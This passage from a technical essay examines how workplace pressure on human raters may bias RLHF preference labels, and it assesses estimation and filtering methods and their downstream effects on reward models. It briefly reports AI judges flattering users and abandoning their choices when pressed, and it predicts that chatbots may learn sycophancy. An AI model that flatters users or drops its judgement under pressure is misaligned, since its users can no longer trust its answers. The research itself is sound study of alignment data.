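But $\lambda$ cannot be estimated from the labels alone. If nobody follows the norm, the 48% reflects a real difference of −0.080. If 40% of raters follow it, then 80% of the others must prefer A, and the real difference is 1.386. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and collecting more labels in the same way would not distinguish them. More generally, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Even rankings might not separate fear from real preference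 here, since a frightened rater could rank three answers by how cautious they look.

The developer therefore needs something that changes $\lambda$ without changing what raters prefer, a condition economists call an exclusion restriction. Randomly assigning raters to private or observed labelling is suitable because the two groups have the same preferences on average. If 60% choose A in private and 48% do so when observed, and if privacy removes all the pressure, then $\lambda$ is 0 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Country is unsuitable because tastes as well as pressures may differ between countries. Pay is also unsuitable if higher pay attracts different people.

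If privacy doesn't remove all the pressure, random assignment only narrows the range of possible answers. Suppose 5% of the private raters still follow the norm. The private share for A is then 57%, and a developer who treated that share as free of pressure would estimate a difference of 0.282. That is too low, but it is still useful as a lower limit, provided that the remaining pressure favours B. *Inference on Two-Component Mixtures Under Tail Restrictions* (Jochmans, Henry and Salanié, 2021) explains that, for mixtures in general, an exclusion restriction alone also leaves a range of answers. The paper gets an exact answer by also assuming that extreme values at each end come almost entirely from one of the two groups. A choice between two answers has no extreme values, so the developer has to rely on the assumption that private raters are free of pressure.

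A developer that can collect all its labels in private should do so and train on those. The mixture is useful for the much larger number of labels the developer has already collected under observation. An experiment on a few contested subjects could estimate $\lambda$ for each, and the developer could apply those estimates to the old labels on the same subjects.

Motive scores can also help to estimate $\lambda$, even when they are too inaccurate for deletion. The test in the example flags 60% of pressured labels and 30% of sincere ones, and it flags 36% of labels overall. Since

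$$0.36 = 0.6\lambda + 0.3(1-\lambda),$$

$\lambda$ must be 0.2, and the developer again recovers the true difference. This works even when the false alarms fall mostly on people who chose B, because the calculation uses only the total number of flags.

It fails when the developer carries the same error rates over to a question on which opinion differs. Suppose nobody is under pressure on a second question, and only 30% of raters prefer the blunt answer. If the test wrongly flags 10% of those who choose bluntness and 60% of those who choose caution, it will flag 45% of the labels. The formula then gives $\lambda=0.5$, and the developer, mistaking sincere caution for fear, concludes that 60% of raters secretly prefer bluntness, twice the true figure. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure false alarms separately for each answer and each kind of question.

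### Methods that estimate reliability from the labels

Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 look for bad labels without asking raters anything. Most are variants of direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the labels without a separate reward model but commonly uses the same Bradley–Terry formula. These methods mainly address mistakes and inconsistency, and they can give wrong results when raters are under the same pressure.

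The method closest to the mixture comes from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*. If $p$ is the probability that a rater truly prefers an answer, they write the probability that the dataset records a preference for it as

$$(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that something reversed the label. A reversal can go either way, whereas a norm pushes everyone in the same direction. This matters in the cancer example. Random reversals pull the shares towards 50–50, so correcting for them moves the shares further apart. With a reversal rate of 20%, the formula turns the observed 48% for A into 46.7%, and the estimated difference moves from −0.080 to −0.134, away from the truth.

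Xu and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ vary between pairs, according to the length of the answers, how predictable the text is and how clearly the model separates the two answers. But they deliberately chose features that don't depend on which answer the rater picked, so on any one pair, a label for caution is exactly as suspect as a label for bluntness. They proved that the method recovers the right preferences if its estimates of $\varepsilon$ are right, and tested it mainly on reversals they simulated from such features.

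Other methods treat a label as suspect when it contradicts the model being trained. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give a label full weight when it matches the model's preference and less weight the more it contradicts that preference. They randomly reversed between 10% and 30% of the labels in a dataset and fine-tuned a language model on the result. Their method flagged 30–31% of the reversed labels and 11–13% of the correct ones. Its sensitivity was half that of the imaginary motive test, but its specificity was better.

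Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can learn from one label. If a label is as likely to be reversed as not, even a test that knew the true difference in reward, $d$, would misclassify it with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

Under a Bradley-Terry model, when two responses differ in score by 0.405, a labeller picks the lower-scored one 40% of the time, which is close to chance. Score differences are small on contested questions, so labels are least informative where pressure matters most. This is a good reason to collect other evidence, such as labellers' motives or labels given in private.

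Luo and colleagues also assume, for their guarantees, that the model starts out pointing in roughly the right direction, and they warn that reversals tied to particular features can prevent this. Pressure towards caution is such a case. Once the model has learned to favour caution, the labels that contradict it are sincere preferences for blunt answers.

The same thing can happen to whole people. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability $\eta$ for each rater and weight her labels by the probability that they are correct:

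$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)},$$

where $p$ is now the model's probability for the answer she chose. Suppose pressure has taught the model that 70% of people prefer caution. A rater with a reliability of 0.9 who chooses the cautious answer gets a weight of 0.95, but if she chooses the blunt one she gets 0.79. The method then resets her reliability to the average weight of her labels. If she always prefers bluntness on such pairs, her reliability drops to 0.79, and her next weight is only 0.62. A candid rater among frightened colleagues would gradually lose her influence.

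Cao and colleagues proved that their method finds raters' true reliability if the model already predicts true preferences perfectly. They acknowledge that it might fail if the model starts out badly wrong about those preferences. When they applied it to a dataset with 227 human raters, it gave most of them high weights and a minority lower ones. The weights don't show whether that minority was careless or just disagreed with the others.

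Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also reward agreement directly, giving a pair more weight when reliable raters agree about it. Their consistency score runs from 0 to 1, and is 0.03 when five equally reliable raters split three to two. If the two dissenters join the majority under pressure, the score rises to 1. The developer would then give the most weight to the pair where pressure had been most effective. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines a similar problem among AI judges, whose shared training can lead them to make the same mistakes. Five such judges provide less evidence than five independent ones, and the same is true of raters who share a guide to avoiding a ban.

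Ghafouri and colleagues propose weighting raters by their consistency instead, which would spare a steady dissenter but also a steadily frightened rater.

Some models allow for raters who report the opposite of what is true. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) discusses methods that give each rater a positive or negative trust value, so that even a consistently wrong rater provides useful information. But the model fits the data equally well if the developer reverses the sign of every trust value and every score, so developers need information from outside the dataset to establish who is trustworthy. Private labels could provide this for most of these methods if developers measured each rater's reliability by agreement with choices made in private, rather than with colleagues' observed choices.

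### When raters learn how their answers are used

Another weakness of a motive score is that raters control it. If the developer doesn't pay for deleted labels, a rater who admits she was afraid of the reviewer loses money. She can avoid this by claiming she thought the answer was important. One sentence in a guide shared among workers would be enough to teach everyone to say this.

Even partial concealment could make the filter useless or harmful. Suppose half of the pressured raters whom the test would have caught now hide their motives, while sincere raters answer as before. Sensitivity falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so the test flags 30% of pressured labels and, if false alarms are spread evenly, 30% of sincere ones. The developer deletes 300 labels and the estimated difference stays at −0.080. If sensitivity falls to 0.1, the estimate drops to −0.184, which is worse than not filtering. Such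 concealment is plausible because the raters who are most afraid of a reviewer also have the most reason to hide their fear, and those who still admit to guilt may be those who feel secure.

How much raters would conceal is unknown. Antin and Shaw's list experiment showed that crowdworkers misreport their motives, but it didn't test what they do when an answer can cost them a payment.

Paying for every label, whatever the stated motive, would remove the most obvious reason to lie, but it would not deter raters who want to influence the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that people may misreport their preferences to bring a model closer to their own beliefs. The same people could misreport their motives. A rater who cares strongly that chatbots should be gentle has a reason to describe her choice as a conviction, even if guilt played a part,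 because the developer will then count it in full.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that the way developers obtain feedback determines which preferences they observe and how much raters lose by being truthful. The three treatments differ on the second point. Deletion visibly penalizes a rater for admitting she felt pressure, especially if she goes unpaid. A mixture model that uses the scores only to estimate how common pressure is on a subject penalizes her almost not at all, since her answer barely changes the estimate and her label stays in the data. An outside research group could collect the answers and pass on only the totals, so that nobody who manages contracts would see an individual's motives.

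Raters may not believe such promises. The developer can check by telling a random half of them that their answers may affect which labels it uses. If that half reports less fear and guilt, some raters are adjusting their answers. Any sensitivity researchers measured before the filter existed would then be too high, and they would have to measure it again under the rules raters face.

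## What such filtering would change in a reward model

Nobody appears to have trained a reward model on labels filtered by motive, so the effects can only be predicted. In the nearest precedent, presented at ICML in 2026, Ghafouri and colleagues filtered raters by how consistently they answered and measured how this changed the raters' collective verdicts. Other researchers have studied how changes in labels alter reward models.

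### Filtering raters by consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses by how much each reveals about the rater's values. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale, and some scored the same reply more than once.

- Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but gives an answer anyway. One person scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
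- Constructed preference: the rater puts together a judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive the next.
- Measurement artefact: the score reflects confusion or a fault in the task. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's question received a 47 and a 1 from the same person.
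- Genuine preference: the rater has a real view, though it may not be settled. One person gave 63 and 85 to a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

The team found 44 cases in which the same person had given identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. It classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares are weak evidence about PRISM as a whole, because the team looked only at inconsistent scores and relied on its own judgement of whether anyone could care about the content.

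The team proposes four checks: repeat an item at a later date, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, and compare a rater's answers on related items. The team tried rewording on the dataset from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States judged how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

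For the filter itself, the team grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater on each theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of her scores picked at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that a rater's scores vary less within the theme than overall. The more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The team also drew panels of five raters, took majority votes on whether each prompt was harmful, and reports that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

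The 18.6% figure may be too high. The paper's appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. If the 18.6% includes both counts, removing the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of prompts. A random half of the raters would also disagree with the full group on some prompts where the vote was close, and the paper doesn't report how many.

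Raters' age, education, income, politics, religion and scores on several psychological measures barely predicted their inconsistency. The ratio varied much more between themes than between people. So a developer can't avoid inconsistent labels by hiring a certain type of person. However, the traits tested did not include fear of a reviewer or other pressures at work, which might have predicted more.

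The team did not train a reward model, and it calls the effect on one an open question. It argues that a better statistical model could not simply absorb the inconsistencies as noise, because constructed preferences contain some information about values and non-attitudes contain none, so the two need different treatment. Carelessness does not fully explain the inconsistencies, since people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. Repeating 5% of the items to check for consistency would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. The team acknowledges that nobody knows how common these problems are in the datasets companies use.

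The study's most important reply is to the objection that errors average out over many raters. The less consistent raters were also more lenient, so their errors would not cancel. But part of that pattern may come from how the team measured inconsistency.

### Why a conforming rater would pass

A rater who consistently defers to a reviewer would pass every consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid label. They are concerned about raters who consistently apply an unusual reading of the instructions, and extending that concern to compliance pressure is an untested inference.

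Filtering by the inconsistency ratio might even favour a rater who follows a norm over one who judges each prompt on its merits. Suppose two raters score five prompts about drugs, ranging from how addiction develops to how to make a dangerous drug at home. One considers each prompt separately and gives 10, 35, 60, 80 and 95. The other has learned that reviewers dislike anything about drugs and gives 88, 90, 92, 95 and 95. The variances are 934 and 7.6. If each rater's scores on randomly picked prompts have a variance of 900, dividing by it gives ratios of 1.04 and 0.01. The filter would therefore keep the rater who follows the norm and probably drop the one who thought about each prompt.

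This could also explain some of the 13-point gap. A person who scores nearly everything in a theme as very harmful has little room to vary, so they will look both strict and consistent.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that checks on agreement between raters can also miss pressure when the raters share working conditions. Consistency and motive scores would therefore detect different problems, since a rater may click at random without feeling any pressure, or give consistent answers out of fear.

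### From labels to rewards

A small number of labels can change a reward model if they consistently favor the same feature. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed all answers containing lists from a training set. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used a list, and labelled the one with the list as better. Without the added pairs, the reward model scored answers with lists higher 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%.

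The effect was so large partly because nothing else in the data taught the model about lists. Labels on a rare subject, such as how to discuss a dying parent, might have similar influence if nearly all of them followed one norm. But the pattern would be less clear, because blunt and cautious answers usually differ in many other ways, and some raters would still choose the blunt one.

Zhang and colleagues also tried deleting all pairs in which either answer had lists or bold text. This removed most of the bias but also 57% of the data, and the reward model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 83.1% to 75.5%. Another version scored quality and formatting separately, then used only the quality score. It removed the bias almost as well and scored 82.9% on the same questions. This is some reason to model a norm instead of deleting the labels it may have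 affected. However, a developer can see formatting in the text but has to infer a rater's fear from what she reports.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's early preference data and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers in a small model, while a larger model required 33%. Accuracy changed much less, dropping 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed, which a developer could easily miss.

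Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the 30% of labels with the clearest preferences left the reward model largely intact, but reversing the 30% that were the closest calls nearly destroyed its ability to rank answers. Mild pressure mostly changes close calls, so it may do more damage than one would expect from the number of affected labels. But Wu's test was harsher than pressure would be, because it reversed every label on those pairs and pressure would change only some.

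Wu also ran an experiment that casts doubt on motive scores. Fifty people chose between AI answers and then explained their choices, but on some trials the screen showed the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some wrote detailed reasons for preferring the answer they had turned down. They were explaining an answer's merits, not reporting fear or guilt, but a rater who can sincerely justify a choice she never made might also misreport why she made a real one.

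Reward models do not learn every label. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) compared a reward model before and after it trained on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's data. They used GPT-4 to tag each text for features such as harmlessness and eloquence, then estimated how much each feature added to the score. Training on the labels reversed the effect of harmlessness, which lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points before training and raised it by 2.09 afterwards.

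Yet the trained version still gave the rejected answer a higher score in 26% of pairs. In the pairs that both versions got wrong, GPT-4's tags usually disagreed with the human label too. Many of those labels were probably mistakes or unusual opinions. The model had not learned them, so deleting them might change little. Labels that follow a shared norm form a pattern that the model probably does learn, so deleting them should have more effect.

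Reward models can also rely on superficial features more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vague claims. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's. The training data may be part of the cause. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models were still biased on length, flattery and overconfidence. A motive filter would probably not fix this, because a rater who likes long answers is under no pressure to choose them.

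### From rewards to behaviour

The next stage of training can turn small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour. In theory, a language model that trains on a reward $r$ ends up giving answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model pursues reward. Zhang and colleagues used a setting equivalent to $\beta = 10$ in one of their experiments.

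Suppose a model starts out giving the blunt and the cautious answer about the father's cancer equally often. In the earlier worked example, the blunt answer's reward was 0.080 lower than the cautious answer's with unfiltered labels, and 0.100 higher after filtering with evenly spread false alarms. With $\beta = 10$, the trained model would give the blunt answer 31% of the time without filtering and 73% with it. With the true difference of 0.405, it would give the blunt answer 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters prefer it. So a filter that barely changes the reward model could noticeably change the chatbot, and even perfect labels would not make the chatbot reflect how divided people are.

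Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but Zhang and colleagues saw amplification too. Their language models used more lists and bold text after training on a biased reward model, especially when training repeatedly generated and scored new answers.

### What filtering can't change

Filtering the labels would not remove differences in values that a reward model inherits from its underlying language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love". The same split appeared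 when the team trained its own reward models on identical preference data.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found a similar limit by comparing seven reward models with people's opinions. The models' match with all PRISM participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it depended more on the model than on the group of participants. But on a set of American opinion surveys, different models tended to match the same groups best. The models differed in both training data and design, so the study can't show how much the raters contributed to the results.

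*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the raters' contribution. The team asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained language models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better on the team's measure of emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's and men's ratings differed by 3.4 points on toxicity. How the team handled disagreement between raters had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote did.

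A motive filter would remove some of a group's labels rather than replace the whole group, so a reasonable first guess is that its average effect would be a few points or less. The effect could be much larger on a subject where most raters follow the same norm.

Filtering also can't recover a preference that neither answer reflects. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that training methods failed to teach a model particular values when the candidate answers were too alike. When the answers differed more, the fine-tuned models' win rates rose from about chance to 70–90%. If both answers about the father's cancer avoid giving a figure, a rater who wants bluntness can't show that by choosing between them, whatever her motives.

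### Predicted effects by subject

The following predictions combine these results with the earlier evidence about pressure. None comes from a test of a motive filter.

On questions with checkable answers, filtering labels by the rater's motive should change the reward model little. Pressure mostly makes raters more careful on these questions, so the labels the filter would remove are at least as likely to be right as the rest. If anxious raters are the ones who notice wrong dates and invented quotations, removing their labels would make the model slightly worse.

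The effect on questions about harm is probably larger, but its direction depends on the employer. Removing labels given out of fear should make a reward model more likely to accept frank answers about illness, drugs or sex where reviewers reward caution, and stricter where clients tell workers to tolerate offensive posts. If the filter also removes sincere labels because the raters mentioned guilt, the model could become more permissive than the raters want. Ghafouri and colleagues' filter made harm judgements stricter, so two filters designed to capture genuine preferences could have opposite effects on a model.

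Filtering out labels given out of guilt may make a reward model more biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models and studied five closely. The leading models preferred sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but favoured stereotypical sentences about gender and occupation. This may be because raters are more alert to racism than to the assumption that nurses are women. If so, the filter would weaken the model's resistance to racial stereotypes without improving its treatment of gender. The underlying language models could equally be the cause.

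On political questions, even the direction of the change is unknown. Many raters probably expect a reviewer to prefer the neutral answer, so filtering out pressured labels might make a model more likely to take sides. Which side it took would depend on which raters the vendor had hired and which of them felt free to say what they thought. A filter that removed more labels from one party's supporters could shift the model's politics even if it correctly identified every pressured label.

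The effect on politeness is easier to predict. Removing pressured labels should make the model a little blunter, because employers usually ask for warmth and courtesy, and few reviewers would penalise a rater for choosing the politer answer. The change may be small, since many people sincerely like courtesy and have internalised its rules.

A successful filter could make the model worse at discouraging flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's own views. A rater who enjoys such answers but has been told to mark them down may report that she chose the less flattering one only because a reviewer would check. The filter would remove her label and keep those of colleagues who ignored the instruction. The remaining data would reflect more accurately what people enjoy, but the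 chatbot trained on it would flatter users more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that most evidence linking flattery to preference labels is observational and doesn't cleanly separate the causes, so this prediction is plausible but uncertain.

### Human labels and AI judges

The effect on a finished chatbot also depends on how much of its training uses human preferences. Developers now often write down principles and have an AI model judge which answer follows them better. They also train models on tasks whose results a program can check. Outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI labels, so they can't say how much better human preference data would change the latest models.

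Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human feedback still matters for safety, personalisation and evaluation, though they accept that it may become less central. People also choose the written principles, and researchers typically judge an AI evaluator by how well it agrees with human raters. If those raters were under pressure, high agreement may mean that the AI has learned to reproduce the effects of that pressure.

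Replacing human raters with AI judges would remove the fear of rejection or of losing a contract, without guaranteeing labels that anyone endorses. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the more flattering answer about half the time, while AI evaluators chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. When Wu told AI judges which answer they had picked and then pressed them to switch, the median switch rate across 13 models was 91%.

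### A test against random deletion

Testing whether a motive filter works requires training reward models with and without it and comparing them on labels that people gave freely. Yeh and Li (2025) ran a similar comparison of 13 existing methods for cleaning preference data in *Clean First, Align Later*. On one of their four datasets, eight methods lowered the average quality score of the resulting language model. The five that raised it all removed suspect data instead of reversing its labels.

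But Yeh and Li measured quality with an AI model's scores. Their most successful method used a committee of reward models to decide which labels to remove, so it may have done well partly because the committee and the scoring model favored similar responses. Testing a motive filter requires human judges who work in private.

Researchers would first collect labels under normal working conditions, with motive questions, on both contested and checkable subjects. They would then train reward models from the same language model on several versions of the data:

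- all the labels;
- the labels that pass the motive filter;
- random subsets of the same size as the filtered data;
- matched subsets, in which the researchers delete labels at random but remove as many cautious and blunt choices on each subject as the filter did.

The random subsets show how much of any change comes from having less data. The matched subsets show whether the filter found the right labels or merely removed more cautious ones.

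New raters, recruited in the same way as the first group, would judge new pairs of answers in private. Five hundred pairs with 20 labels each would cost about $5,000 at the pay rate assumed earlier. The answers in each pair should differ clearly on the point at issue. Researchers should also keep the wording of the questions fixed, because changing it could obscure the effect of any filter. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's study, a change of prompt alone raised one model's accuracy on a set of everyday moral questions from 39% to nearly 100%.

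Accuracy is too crude to measure the main result. Suppose 60% of private raters choose the cautious answer, and filtering lowers a reward model's prediction from 70% to 62%. The model picks the cautious answer either way, so its accuracy stays at 60%, but its Bradley–Terry penalty improves from 0.696 to 0.674 per label. Since reward models can differ in scale, researchers should multiply each model's scores by a constant fitted to a separate set of private labels before comparing penalties.

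Chance also affects training, so comparing the filter with one random subset is not enough. With 19 random subsets, a filter that did nothing useful would have only a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all. Repeating the comparison with a second language model would show whether the result depends on the choice of model.

If the filtered model predicts private labels better than models trained on random subsets do on contested subjects, and about equally well on checkable ones, the filter has worked as its supporters hope. If it beats the models trained on random subsets but not those trained on matched subsets, the motive scores indicate roughly how many cautious labels to discount on each subject, but not which ones. The developer could then use the scores in a mixture model and keep all the labels. If the filtered model does worse than the models trained on random subsets, the filter has probably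 removed sincere labels along with those given out of fear.

Because later training magnifies small differences, researchers should also test how the reward models affect a chatbot's answers. An inexpensive test is to generate 64 answers to each question, select the one each reward model scores highest, and ask the private raters which of the selected answers they prefer. The reward model's own scores can't replace these ratings. When Wu tried this procedure with a reward model trained on half-reversed labels, its scores for the selected answers kept rising as it chose from more answers, but the scores from a reward model trained on the original labels did not improve.
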